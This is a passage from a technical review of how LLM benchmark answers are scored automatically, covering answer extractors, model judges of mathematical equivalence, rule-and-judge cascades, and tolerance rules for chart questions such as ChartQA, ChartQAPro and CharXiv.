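Errors in the tested model's favour are also easy to miss in a cascade, which never rechecks the answers it has accepted. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) used a rule-based program to extract the answer first, then used Llama 3 70B to extract it again only if the first result didn't match the reference answer. If the reference answer is 2 and the response is "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls", the program extracts 2 and accepts the response, even though its answer is 9. The researchers noticed only a handful of such errors across all models, while the second step greatly reduced false rejections for a few models, so the trade-off looks worthwhile in that case.

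### Measured error rates

Yu and colleagues tested extractors on 4,482 responses from eight models. Two people labelled the final answer in each response, and the team settled disagreements with a further check. GPT-4's extraction matched the human label on 69.6% of responses, and on 67.0% of the 640 responses to maths questions. The team also trained small models, called xFinder, specifically for extraction. The table shows the share of maths answers each method extracted correctly and the share of final verdicts it got right on those questions.

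| Method | Correct extractions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEval (rules) | 17.8% | 53.3% |
| LM Eval Harness (rules) | 20.9% | 58.1% |
| OpenCompass (rules) | 68.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 as extractor | 67.0% | not reported |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5% | 99.7% |

GPT-4's 67% is far below the figure of more than 99.5% for MathVista. Part of the difference is that the responses were harder to read, because they came from mostly small models and the prompts didn't ask for a fixed closing sentence. The labels were also strict about form. For an answer of $10,000 the label is 10000, so GPT-4 may have lost marks for keeping the comma. It could probably interpret most of the responses. When it judged the same maths responses directly, with the reference answer, its verdict was right 93.1% of the time, or 96.1% when it reasoned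 first. MathVista's worked examples may also have helped by showing GPT-4 what form to return.

The verdicts are much more accurate than the extractions because an extraction error often doesn't change the verdict when the response is wrong anyway. In the OpenCompass example above, the response's answer was D, the rules extracted A and the reference answer was C, so the verdict of "wrong" was correct by luck. For the smaller xFinder model, about 49 of the 640 maths extractions were wrong but only 2 of the verdicts were.

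That protection weakens as tested models improve. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, almost every failed extraction will cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. An extractor that makes the same number of mistakes will therefore lower the scores of today's models more than it lowered those of the small models in this test.

Yu and colleagues conclude that extraction followed by matching beats direct judging, since xFinder's best overall verdict accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4. The comparison favours xFinder somewhat, because it learned the team's labelling conventions during training and GPT-4 did not. Well-chosen rules can also do as well as xFinder on a particular benchmark. On GSM8K, the rules in LM Eval Harness gave Llama 3 8B 80.3%, almost the same as xFinder's 80.2%, while UltraEval's rules gave it 2.2%.

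*LogicSkills* reports much higher accuracy for its extractor, 98–99% on 100 items. An initial evaluator, apparently another language model, flagged five possible errors. A person then reviewed those five and ten of the other 95, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. No person checked the remaining 85 items, so the estimate depends on the evaluator having missed very few errors among them.

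### An audit of rejected answers

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven AI systems through both the chatbot website and the programming interface (API) that developers use. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. Extraction errors could produce a gap that small if they were more common in one set of responses than in the other.

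GPT-4o mini extracted the final answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions, with fixed patterns as a backup. It was prompted to focus on the final answer and to return "NONE" if the response gave no clear answer or, for multiple choice, ranked several options. Across the whole study, including benchmarks scored in other ways, 101,977 of 102,048 responses received a score, and the accuracy figures exclude the other 71. The paper is inconsistent about what happens after "NONE". One passage says the question is removed from the calculation, but another says the backup patterns can still supply an answer, which could give a score to a refusal that mentions an option letter.

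One of the researchers then audited the pipeline by hand. For each combination of system, benchmark and access route, the researcher took the lowest-scoring run and checked every response that the pipeline had marked wrong or had failed to extract an answer from. For AA-Omniscience, a free-response benchmark that GPT-4o mini graded directly, the researcher checked a random sample of 100 instead. The researcher disagreed with the pipeline on 17 of 1,280 items (98.7% agreement), including 10 of the 253 from TruthfulQA and none of the 88 from GSM8K.

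The audit gives good evidence that false rejections were rare. The lowest-scoring TruthfulQA runs contain roughly 2,150 responses, so even if all ten disagreements were false rejections, they would lower the average score by only about half a point. These runs are also a sensible place to look for false rejections, since each false rejection lowers a run's score.

But outside AA-Omniscience, nobody checked the answers that the pipeline had accepted. On GSM8K, the 88 reviewed items were under 3% of the responses in those runs. If GPT-4o mini returned the reference answer when the response had given a different one, the pipeline marked the response correct and the audit did not cover it. An extractor that solves the problem itself would make this error. The error was probably uncommon here, because GPT-4o mini could write at most 4 tokens for an option letter and 16 for a number, which leaves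 little room for working. Reviewing a random sample of accepted answers would have tested for it directly. If a sample of 300 contained no errors, the upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers would be about 1%. The comparison between websites and APIs would need a sample of that size from each.

### Replacing a grader with an extractor

AI4Math, a mathematics benchmark with 105 questions, initially used GPT-4o to grade responses and compared its marks with mathematicians' marks.

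| Tested model | Marked by GPT-4o | Marked by mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.1% | 53.3% |

GPT-4o marked all three models far too low and ranked DeepSeek-R1 above o3-mini, whereas the mathematicians ranked o3-mini higher. It credited o3-mini with 25 fewer correct answers than the mathematicians did, so it must have rejected at least 25 of the 78 they accepted. The team also found that GPT-4o accepted some wrong answers. They don't say whether it was given the reference answers. Having those makes a large difference to a judge's accuracy, so we can't conclude much from these results about judges that have them.

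The team used a language model only to find the answer in the response, having decided that a model should not make the final decision. A program then converted number words to digits, put fractions, decimals and scientific notation into a common form, and compared the result with the mathematicians' answer. Review time fell from about an hour and a half per tested model to between three and five minutes.

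String comparison still missed some correct answers, so the team added a step that compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text. This step can match "infinity" with "infinite", and the team reports that it recovered a further 15% of correct answers. It also brings back some of the risk the team wanted to avoid, because two phrases can have similar embeddings without being mathematically equal. "Increasing" and "decreasing", for example, appear in very similar contexts. The team describes the system as deterministic, but the extraction step can vary between runs. The team also says the system reproduces the mathematicians' marking with high fidelity, but gives no agreement rate or count of false acceptances.

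## Judging whether two mathematical answers are equivalent

The AI4Math team used a program to judge whether answers were equivalent. Many newer benchmarks use a language model instead, mainly because it can take the question into account.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Two answers can be equivalent because they have the same text, have the same mathematical value, or are both acceptable answers to the question. Exact matching checks whether the text is the same, and computer algebra checks whether the value is the same. The mark should depend on whether the answer is acceptable, and judging that requires the question as well as the two answers.

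| Reference answer | Model's answer | Same text? | Same value? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 6/8 | no | yes | yes, unless the question asks for lowest terms |
| 0.5π | 90° | no | yes | yes, if the question asks for an angle in any unit |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | no | yes | yes, unless the question asks for hours |
| √8 | 2.83 | no | no | only if the question allows rounding |
| 3 and −3 | 3 | no | no | no, if the question asks for every solution |
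| x² + C | x² | no | no | only if any one antiderivative will do |

Rule-based scorers can reject a correct answer because its units differ from those of the reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of equivalent answers, 90° and 0.5π, and 3 hours and 180 minutes. The degree sign means "times π/180", so 90° is exactly 0.5π, but a program that deletes the sign compares 90 with about 1.57. Similarly, a program that deletes "hours" and "minutes" compares 3 with 180.

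An answer can also be acceptable when its value differs from the reference answer. If a question asks for a number whose square is 9 and the reference answer is 3, −3 is also correct. Similarly, x² is a complete answer if the question asks for an antiderivative of 2x (a function whose derivative is 2x), but if it asks for the general antiderivative, the answer must include the constant of integration, C. Subtracting x² from x² + C leaves C in both cases, so a computer algebra system can't determine from the difference whether x² is acceptable.

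Some cases are debatable even for people. In one problem from *VerifyBench*, a benchmark for testing judges, Zoe picks five apples, six stay on the tree, and the question asks for the difference between the two numbers. The reference answer is 1 and the response gives −1. The human annotators accepted −1. The judge, a small open-weight OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, rejected it because 1 and −1 are different numbers, and a strict teacher might do the same.

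The wording of the judge's prompt often determines whether two answers count as equivalent. The prompt in *VerifyBench* tells the judge to ignore "irrelevant details" such as units, symbols, approximation and form. This helps a judge accept 180 minutes for 3 hours. Taken literally, though, it would also let a judge accept 3 minutes for 3 hours, or 2.83 for √8 when the question demands an exact value. Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for the untrained models they tested as judges, to reduce overthinking. Those judges could compare values but could not check them against the question's requirements.

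### Extraction and judgement in one call

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from specialists in many fields, has a widely copied judge prompt that combines extraction with the equivalence judgement. The judge receives the question, the whole response and the reference answer, and fills in four fields in order:

1. the final answer in the response, or "None" if there isn't one
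2. an explanation of whether that answer matches the reference answer
3. "yes" or "no"
4. the confidence that the tested model stated in its response, which the benchmark uses to check whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

The prompt forbids the judge from solving the problem or arguing for a different answer in its explanation. This keeps the judge from replacing the reference answer with its own, which is usually desirable, but it also means the judge doesn't challenge a mistaken reference answer. The prompt allows a small margin of error on numerical problems and otherwise requires a verdict of "no" for any inconsistency or ambiguity.

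For the earlier response about the diagonal of a square, which ended "so the length is 2√2, about 2.83", the judge should copy 2√2, explain that it equals √8, and answer "yes". If the response had given only 2.83, the judge would probably still accept it. An answer of 2.8 is off by 1%, and because the prompt doesn't define "small", two judges could reasonably reach different verdicts. A response that gives one root when the reference answer has two should fail as an inconsistency. A missing constant of integration is less clear, and the judge would have to check the wording of the question.

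Using one call uses less compute than using two, and a person can check the copied answer when a verdict looks wrong. But the reference answer is already in the prompt when the judge extracts the final answer. If a response gives both 12 and 14 as possible answers and the reference answer is 14, the judge may be more likely to copy 14. MathVista's separate extraction call avoids this problem.

### What reasoning before the verdict adds

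The order of the fields matters because a language model writes its output from left to right, so an explanation placed after the verdict can justify it but not affect it.

A published case in *VerifyBench* shows how writing an explanation can help a judge. The question asks for the possible eccentricities of a hyperbola. According to the judge, gpt-oss-20b, the reference answer is every value from (√5 + 1)/2 upwards, and the response gives every value from √((3 + √5)/2) upwards. The judge first worked out that both lower bounds are about 1.618. It then squared (√5 + 1)/2, got (3 + √5)/2, and accepted the answer. Without room to write, it would have had to compare the two expressions in a single step. The benchmark lists this verdict as an error because a human labelled the response wrong, but the judge's algebra is correct, so the label is probably mistaken.

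The gain in accuracy from letting a judge reason before its verdict varies widely. In tests by Yu and colleagues, reasoning first added only 3 points to GPT-4's accuracy on maths responses. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, three small commercial models judged answers to MATH problems without a reference answer, and their average accuracy rose from 55% to 85% when they could write up to 256 tokens first. That experiment exaggerates the benefit for ordinary benchmark scoring, because the researchers chose the 40 problems so that verdicts without reasoning would be wrong about half the time. Reasoning also helps a judge much more when it has no reference answer.

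Long reasoning can also make a weak judge worse. Huang and colleagues tested two judges with 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen2.5, which reasons briefly, accepted 88% to 96% of correct answers, depending on the dataset. A DeepSeek model that reasons at length accepted 72% to 78%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to small models overthinking straightforward cases.

A judge model that reasons can still give verdicts that contradict each other. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compare eight answers to the same problem in pairs. Sometimes it judged that answer A matched B and B matched C, but that A did not match C. These verdicts can't all be correct if "equivalent" means having the same value, though they can be if rounding is allowed, because A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too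 far apart. The researchers added a rule for repairing such contradictions, and accepted a majority answer only if at least five of the eight answers ended up in one group.

### Rules and small judges on the same responses

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two responses to each question from Qwen and DeepSeek models. GPT-4o compared all 8,000 responses with the reference answers and labelled them correct or incorrect.

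In their main test of rule-based scorers, Huang and colleagues used responses from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The three scorers' precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 99% on every dataset after rounding. The next table gives the scorers' sensitivity, which Huang and colleagues call recall.

| Rule-based scorer | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
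|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The study's headline result is that rule-based scorers have an average sensitivity of 86%, so they reject 14% of correct answers. Both that average and the low of 78% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets, match only the VERL scorer's results. Math-Verify averages 93%, so it rejects half as many correct answers. Evaluators who already use Math-Verify can therefore expect less benefit from adding a model judge than the headline result suggests.

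It takes only a little mathematical knowledge to see that some of the rejected answers were equivalent to the reference answers. In one case, the reference answer was the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, written in standard notation, and the response gave the expanded form n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the reference answer was π/4 and the response gave 45°.

Sensitivity also fell as the tested models got stronger. Math-Verify accepted an average of 92% of correct answers from the two DeepSeek reasoning models, and a larger share from the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the complex questions, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge more often. The three scorers did much worse outside mathematics, accepting only 35% to 58% of correct answers on a set of general science questions.

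All of these figures depend on GPT-4o's labels being correct. Two people checked 1,000 of the labels, 200 of them on the science questions, and their agreement with GPT-4o gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, which is high but still implies disagreement on roughly 3% of responses. Math-Verify's apparent false rejection rate on MATH is 5%, so if GPT-4o was slightly too lenient, a good part of that 5% could be wrong answers that Math-Verify was right to reject. The 12% on Skywork-OR1 is too large to explain this way. Because the two annotators followed the same written instructions as GPT-4o, their agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the instructions well, but not whether the instructions define "equivalent" sensibly.

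Huang and colleagues then had small language models judge only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. On average, about 17% of these were correct. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model found 59% of the correct ones, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. Qwen2.5 at the same size found 51%, and 84% of the answers it accepted were right. These rates are lower than those for whole benchmarks because Math-Verify had already accepted the easy correct answers.

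### Which judges are most accurate

Three recent benchmarks compare judges with human labels. *VerifyBench* (ICLR 2026) contains 2,000 responses, divided evenly among numbers, expressions, multiple choice and text. Half of the responses are correct, and at least two people labelled each one. A harder set of 1,000 responses contains only cases on which five strong judges disagreed three to two. The table shows the accuracy of selected judges.

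| Judge | All answers | Numbers | Expressions | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 98.0% | 94.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 95.2% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 94.8% | 90.2% | 72.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained as a judge) | 92.6% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-8B (trained as a judge) | 92.0% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 83.1% |
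| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 85.6% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

*VerifyBench* gives 72.4% as the highest accuracy on the hard set in its discussion, but the highest in its results table is 87.9%. Wrong answers make up 70.9% of the hard set, so a scorer that rejected every answer would be 70.9% accurate. GPT-4o does barely better than that, and Math-Verify reaches 76.0% mostly because it rejects so many answers.

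Some judges scored low because of how the researchers built the hard set. The five judges used to select its cases split three to two on every one, so at most three could be right each time, and their average score could not exceed 60%. Qwen3-32B was one of the five, so its drop from 95.8% to 71.8% is weak evidence of how it compares with gpt-oss-120b, which took no part in the selection. *Checking the Checkers* cites a drop of about 20 points for general models on hard items, and this selection method probably accounts for much of it.

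The judges made most of their mistakes on answers that can be written in several equivalent ways. Qwen3-32B was right on 87.5% of equations, compared with 97.6% of numbers in general. GPT-4o was right on 78.1% of equations and 87.1% of answers that consisted of several numbers. Judges often rejected a list because its order differed from the reference answer's, even when the order didn't matter. They also rejected unsimplified expressions without checking whether these simplify to the reference answer.

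A separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. It has about 1,000 difficult questions in each of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with long responses from the model QwQ-32B and labels from subject specialists. Judges were generally least accurate on mathematics. When they received the whole response, Qwen3-14B had the highest accuracy on mathematics, at 85.4%, and the best trained judge reached 83.0%. In chemistry, several trained judges scored above 96%. The variety of mathematical notation seems a more likely cause of this gap than the length of the responses or changes of answer partway through, because the same model wrote all the responses. A larger judge wasn't always more accurate, as Qwen3-32B scored only 74.7% on mathematics.

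The AAAI benchmark also compares verdicts limited to 8 tokens with verdicts of up to 4,000. Qwen3 models can't finish reasoning in 8 tokens and gave no usable verdicts. The older Qwen2.5 models were about equally accurate on mathematics either way, probably because they tended to answer immediately even when they had more room. The sensitivity figures from this comparison look less trustworthy. In every subject, the figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models are swapped between the 8-token and 4,000-token results, which looks like a copying error because the models' accuracy hardly changes.

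Aggarwal and colleagues built Principia VerifyBench, the most demanding test of mathematical notation. Its answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. The researchers picked 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, had two people judge each one, and kept the 168 on which both gave the same definite verdict.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Correct answers accepted |
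|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 92.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| o3 | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Math-Verify | 6.0% | 6.7% |

The ranking doesn't establish whether gpt-oss-120b or o3 is the better judge, because their scores differ by only two answers and gpt-oss-120b had written some of the responses it was judging. Math-Verify's 6.0% isn't an estimate of its usual accuracy, because the test includes only answers on which it and o3 disagreed. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two must then be wrong, so a high score for o3 forces a low one for Math-Verify. The test leaves out every answer that both misjudged, as well as the cases that the human judges found difficult. It does show that o3 is nearly always right when the two disagree about complicated answers.

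Several of Math-Verify's false rejections involve harmless changes of notation. In one, the reference answer was a product indexed by n and the response used m, which doesn't change the product. In another, the factors of a probability density came in a different order. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this rejection to the order, but SymPy normally treats reordered factors as equal. Math-Verify may instead have failed to parse the conditions written after the formula, such as "u > 0".

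Across these results, gpt-oss-120b is the strongest judge with published evidence on both general and complicated mathematical answers, with o3 about level on the complicated ones. Both models date from 2025. The results don't include GPT-5.2, which some evaluators now use as a judge, or the stronger models released later in 2026. These newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but how many fewer is unknown.

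### Judges trained for the task

Training a small model only to judge is attractive because an evaluator may need hundreds of thousands of verdicts. To train one, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 1,000 questions and had GPT-4o label them. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then wrote eight judgments of each response. The researchers discarded duplicates and any judgment whose verdict disagreed with GPT-4o's, then trained the same model on the roughly 20,000 that remained.

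Among the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, the trained model found 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. Some of this gain may come from the prompt, because only the trained judges received the original question. General-verifier, a judge of the same size from another team, did better, finding 86% of the correct answers with 90% precision. None of the untrained judges in the comparison, which had up to 7 billion parameters, came close.

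The benefit of training a judge depends on how familiar the answers are. On the complicated answers in Principia VerifyBench, general-verifier matched human judgments only 82.7% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter version of CompassVerifier accepted 65% of the correct answers there, and the 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-4B. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model is the better choice for such answers. The AAAI *VerifyBench* reports more favourable results for trained judges, which led in chemistry and biology, although an untrained model led in mathematics.

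A trained judge also learns the definition of "equivalent" used in its training labels. If GPT-4o accepted rounded values when it labelled the training data, the judge will tend to accept them too, even on a benchmark that requires exact answers. An evaluator can change a general model's policy by editing the prompt, but a trained judge may respond less well to new instructions. For a mathematics benchmark with a few thousand responses, the savings from a small trained judge hardly seem worth that loss of control. A small judge makes more sense when training another model, because it has to run constantly.

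### What a cascade can and cannot repair

A cascade, such as the pipeline with GPT-5.2 in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, checks answers with rules first and gives a judge only the ones the rules reject. This is meant to combine the precision of rules with the flexibility of a judge.

If the rules accept a share s of all correct answers, and the judge accepts a share j of the correct answers that the rules reject, the cascade accepts s + (1 − s) × j of all correct answers. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify accepted 87.7% of correct answers and general-verifier accepted 84% of the rest, so the formula gives 98.0%. Huang and colleagues measured 97.6%. Their results for several cascades on that dataset are below.

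| Judge after Math-Verify | Sensitivity of judge alone | Sensitivity of cascade | Precision of cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.7% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.1% | 90.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97.1% |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 92.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion | 95.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Every cascade accepted more correct answers than either of its parts. The rules compensated for the DeepSeek model's overthinking because they had already accepted most of the straightforward answers. Huang and colleagues summarize the gain as about 3 points of sensitivity, with precision still above 98%, but on Skywork-OR1 the cascades with untrained judges reached a precision of only 94.9% to 97.6%.

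Adding a judge can't remove the rules' false acceptances, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and it may add new ones. If the rules accept a share f of wrong answers and the judge accepts a share g of those the rules reject, the cascade accepts f + (1 − f) × g, which is never less than f.

Precision can hide false acceptances introduced by an added judge. In the table, adding xVerify raised precision from 98.8% to 98.9%, although the number of false acceptances cannot have fallen. Precision rose because the cascade accepted many more correct answers, so the wrong ones became a smaller share of all accepted answers. Specificity is the better figure to check, because it can only stay the same or fall when an evaluator adds a judge in this way.

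The error a judge adds to a score depends on how many wrong answers reach it. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, about 83% of the answers that Math-Verify did not accept were wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 61.5% were wrong. When the tested model is weak, nearly all the answers that reach the judge are wrong, so even a small false acceptance rate can noticeably raise the model's score.

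*Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) examines about 53,000 answers from schoolchildren who used a maths tutor on WhatsApp, mostly in Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa. One question asked for 3² + 3¹, and the rule-based grader marked the answer "=6+6 =12" wrong, although 12 is correct. The researchers gave a language model only the answers that the rules had misgraded, about 1% of the total. When the model reasoned before grading, it graded 92% of them correctly. Henkel and colleagues calculate that this would raise overall accuracy from 98.7% to 99.9%.

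That calculation assumes that the system can identify which answers the rules have misgraded. In practice it can identify only the answers they have rejected, most of which are wrong. The dataset contains 15,278 wrong answers. Suppose that all of the roughly 690 grading errors were false rejections and that the model wrongly accepted 2% of the wrong answers. The model would correct about 635 errors and introduce about 306, so overall accuracy would be 99.3%. The improvement would be about half the size of the reported one.

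The rules' false acceptances matter more when answers are complicated. On ordinary mathematics datasets, the rules' precision is around 99%, so there are few false acceptances for a judge to catch. The published percentages for Principia VerifyBench, which has more complicated answers, imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers and that people judged 88 of those to be wrong. The judge, o3, had rejected all 88, but a cascade that sends o3 only the answers Math-Verify rejects would count them as correct. Aggarwal and colleagues were looking for disagreements, so the 88 can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show that the rules' acceptances of such answers need checking.

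Aggarwal and colleagues send every answer to o3 when they score their own benchmark, which costs more but avoids the problem. They still had to drop 128 of their 2,286 problems because the verdicts on them varied too much. A cheaper option is to keep the cascade and have a judge or a person check a random sample of the answers that the rules accept. An evaluator could also have the second stage recheck acceptances instead of rejections. The AAAI *VerifyBench* recommends something similar, with a lenient general model first and a stricter trained judge second. This can remove false acceptances but can't recover correct answers that the first model rejects.

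## Scoring answers read from charts

The methods for comparing mathematical answers assume that a question has a definite answer, even if people can write it in several ways. Many chart questions have no such answer. Suppose a bar ends just below halfway between the gridlines for 40 and 45, and the chart doesn't print its value. One careful reader might say 42 and another 41.8. These numbers aren't equal, but both are acceptable readings, and the reference answer may itself be an estimate, so the scorer needs a rule for how close is close enough. If the chart did print 42 above the bar, 41.8 would be a misreading.

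Labels cause a different problem. Scientific charts often contain Greek letters, subscripts and exponents, and a model that reads "α" correctly may type it as "alpha".

### The 5% rule

The usual rule for numbers is relaxed accuracy, best known from ChartQA, a 2022 benchmark of questions about bar, line and pie charts. Text answers must match the reference exactly. A number counts as correct if

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.05 × |reference|.

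*Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) explains the 5% tolerance as an allowance for rounding differences. For the bar above, the reference answer is 42, so the scorer accepts any answer from 39.9 to 44.1, which seems reasonable.

The 5% tolerance works badly for years. If the reference answer is 2019, the tolerance is 0.05 × 2019, or 100.95 years, so every year from 1919 to 2119 passes. On a chart that runs from 1950 to 2019, a model could name any year on the axis and be marked correct.

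The tolerance is 5% of the reference answer, so it grows with distance from zero, even though the precision with which someone can read the chart often does not. On an axis from 0 to 100, a person can probably judge a bar's height to within a unit or two wherever the bar ends, but the rule allows an error of 4 for a bar at 80 and only 0.2 for a bar at 4. When the reference answer is 0, the tolerance is also 0, and *Keep Images in Sight* (2026), which still scores ChartQA this way, requires an exact match. The rule can also be too lenient for counts, since it accepts an answer of 21 bars when there are 20.

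*ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for converting documents into data, bases the allowance on the chart instead. When a chart doesn't print its values, an answer can be off by up to 1% of the value or 2% of the range of values on the chart, whichever is larger. The table compares the two rules on a chart whose values run from 0 to 100.

| Reference answer | 5% rule accepts | *ParseBench-2* allows |
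|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76 to 84 | 78 to 82 |
| 20 | 19 to 21 | 18 to 22 |
| 4 | 3.8 to 4.2 | 2 to 6 |

The 2% is meant to be comparable to the errors people made on bar and line charts in earlier studies, although nobody has measured human error on this benchmark's charts. *ParseBench-2* is also stricter when the chart prints its values. If a model reads a printed 412.5 as 420, *ParseBench-2* counts it as a major error, whereas the 5% rule would give full marks because 420 is only 1.8% too high.

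### How ChartQAPro changed the rule

*ChartQAPro* (2025), a harder successor to ChartQA, keeps the 5% margin for most numbers but requires an exact match for years, so 2009 is no longer accepted when the answer is 2008. Multiple-choice and true-or-false answers must also match exactly. The rule for years requires identifying which answers are years, because 2019 could also be a number of patients or cars.

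For other text, *ChartQAPro* replaces exact match with a score based on edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. If d is the edit distance and L is the length of the longer string, the answer earns

1 − d/L if d/L is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

*Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) describes Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity (ANLS) as a metric meant to allow for small errors in reading text and slight variations in wording. It handles typing slips well. For example, "Untied States" scores 0.85 because it is two substitutions away from "United States", which has 13 characters.

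Similar spelling doesn't guarantee similar meaning. If the reference answer is "increase", "decrease" scores 0.75 because only two of its eight letters differ, even though it means the opposite. "Goes up" scores zero, as does "alpha" when the reference answer is "α".

Partial credit also changes what the final percentage means. *Keep Images in Sight* points out that an ANLS score can rise even when the number of exactly correct answers doesn't. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* notes that *ChartQAPro* averages the scores of the items in a list answer, so getting three of four items right earns 0.75. A *ChartQAPro* score of 70% therefore doesn't mean the model answered 70% of the questions correctly, even though papers often call the metric "relaxed accuracy", as they do for ChartQA.

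### CharXiv's judge

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) used a model judge for CharXiv, a benchmark of 2,323 charts from scientific papers. Each chart has four descriptive questions, such as "What is the label of the x-axis?", and one reasoning question. GPT-4o extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the reference answer and scores it 1 or 0. The team decided against exact match because people can type Greek letters and mathematical notation in different ways.

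The judge's instructions depend on the type of question. Reasoning questions have four types.

| Type of answer | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Text written in the chart | the same term in other notation; several terms in any order | any different term, such as "ACC" for "ACC+" |
| Other text | the same meaning, such as "move closer together" for "converge"; if the question lists options, only the exact option | a different meaning or option |
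| Number written in the chart | an equal value in other notation, such as 10⁻² for 0.01 | any other value, such as 0.012 for 0.01 |
| Other number | as above | as above |

Descriptive questions have their own instructions, which require, for example, that the names in a legend be in the right order. One of the four descriptive questions on each chart cannot be answered, for example because it asks for the title of a chart that has none. The reference answer to that question is "Not Applicable", and the judge should also accept "There is no title."

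The prompts don't include the chart, so GPT-4o can't replace the reference answer with its own reading. It writes out the extracted answer before the mark, but the prompts rule out explanations, so it can't work through a difficult comparison in writing. For descriptive questions, it marks five responses per call by default.

CharXiv limits the possible answers through its questions rather than allowing a numerical tolerance. Some questions require a number written in the chart, such as the nearest label on an axis. Others require a whole number or a fixed number of decimal places. If a question asks for one decimal place and the true value is 0.60, readings of 0.56 and 0.64 both round to 0.6 and are marked correct. This works less well near a rounding boundary. If the true value is 0.64, a reading of 0.66 rounds to 0.7 and is marked wrong, although it is off by only 0.02.

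The same answer can get a different mark under each benchmark's scoring rules. In the table below, the CharXiv column assumes that GPT-4o follows its instructions.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | ChartQA | *ChartQAPro* | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (a year) | 1950 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 412.5 | 420 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| α | alpha | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| increase | decrease | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

CharXiv's rules look the most sensible for text answers. For numeric answers, they depend on the question specifying a precision that people can read from the chart.

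### Why did people score only 80.5%?

Wang and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-4o's marks with human marks in their description of the scoring or in the appendices that print the grading prompts. They also had people answer the questions, with the same instructions as the models, and scored their answers the same way. People got 80.5% on reasoning questions and 92.1% on descriptive ones. These scores seem low for questions that shouldn't need specialist knowledge, and the researchers suggest that problems with automated grading or mistakes by the participants could be responsible.

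People scored 77% and 78% on the two types of text question, but 85% and 83% on the two types of number question. If the ban on near misses were the main problem, the number questions should have had the lower scores. The lower text scores would fit better with correct answers being rejected for unusual wording, or with the text questions being harder.

*Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest CharXiv score in July 2026 was 93%, so the judge can have wrongly rejected at most 7% of that model's answers. If it wrongly rejected people's answers at a similar rate, those errors could explain only about a third of the 19.5 points that people lost. People may have worded their answers in ways that were harder to score, and a different judge may have marked the newer responses. Still, participants' own mistakes probably account for most of the lost points.

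### What a small grading error means at 93%

The 93% figure comes from an analysis by Surge AI, the data company that built *Chartography*. It covers models working without tools.

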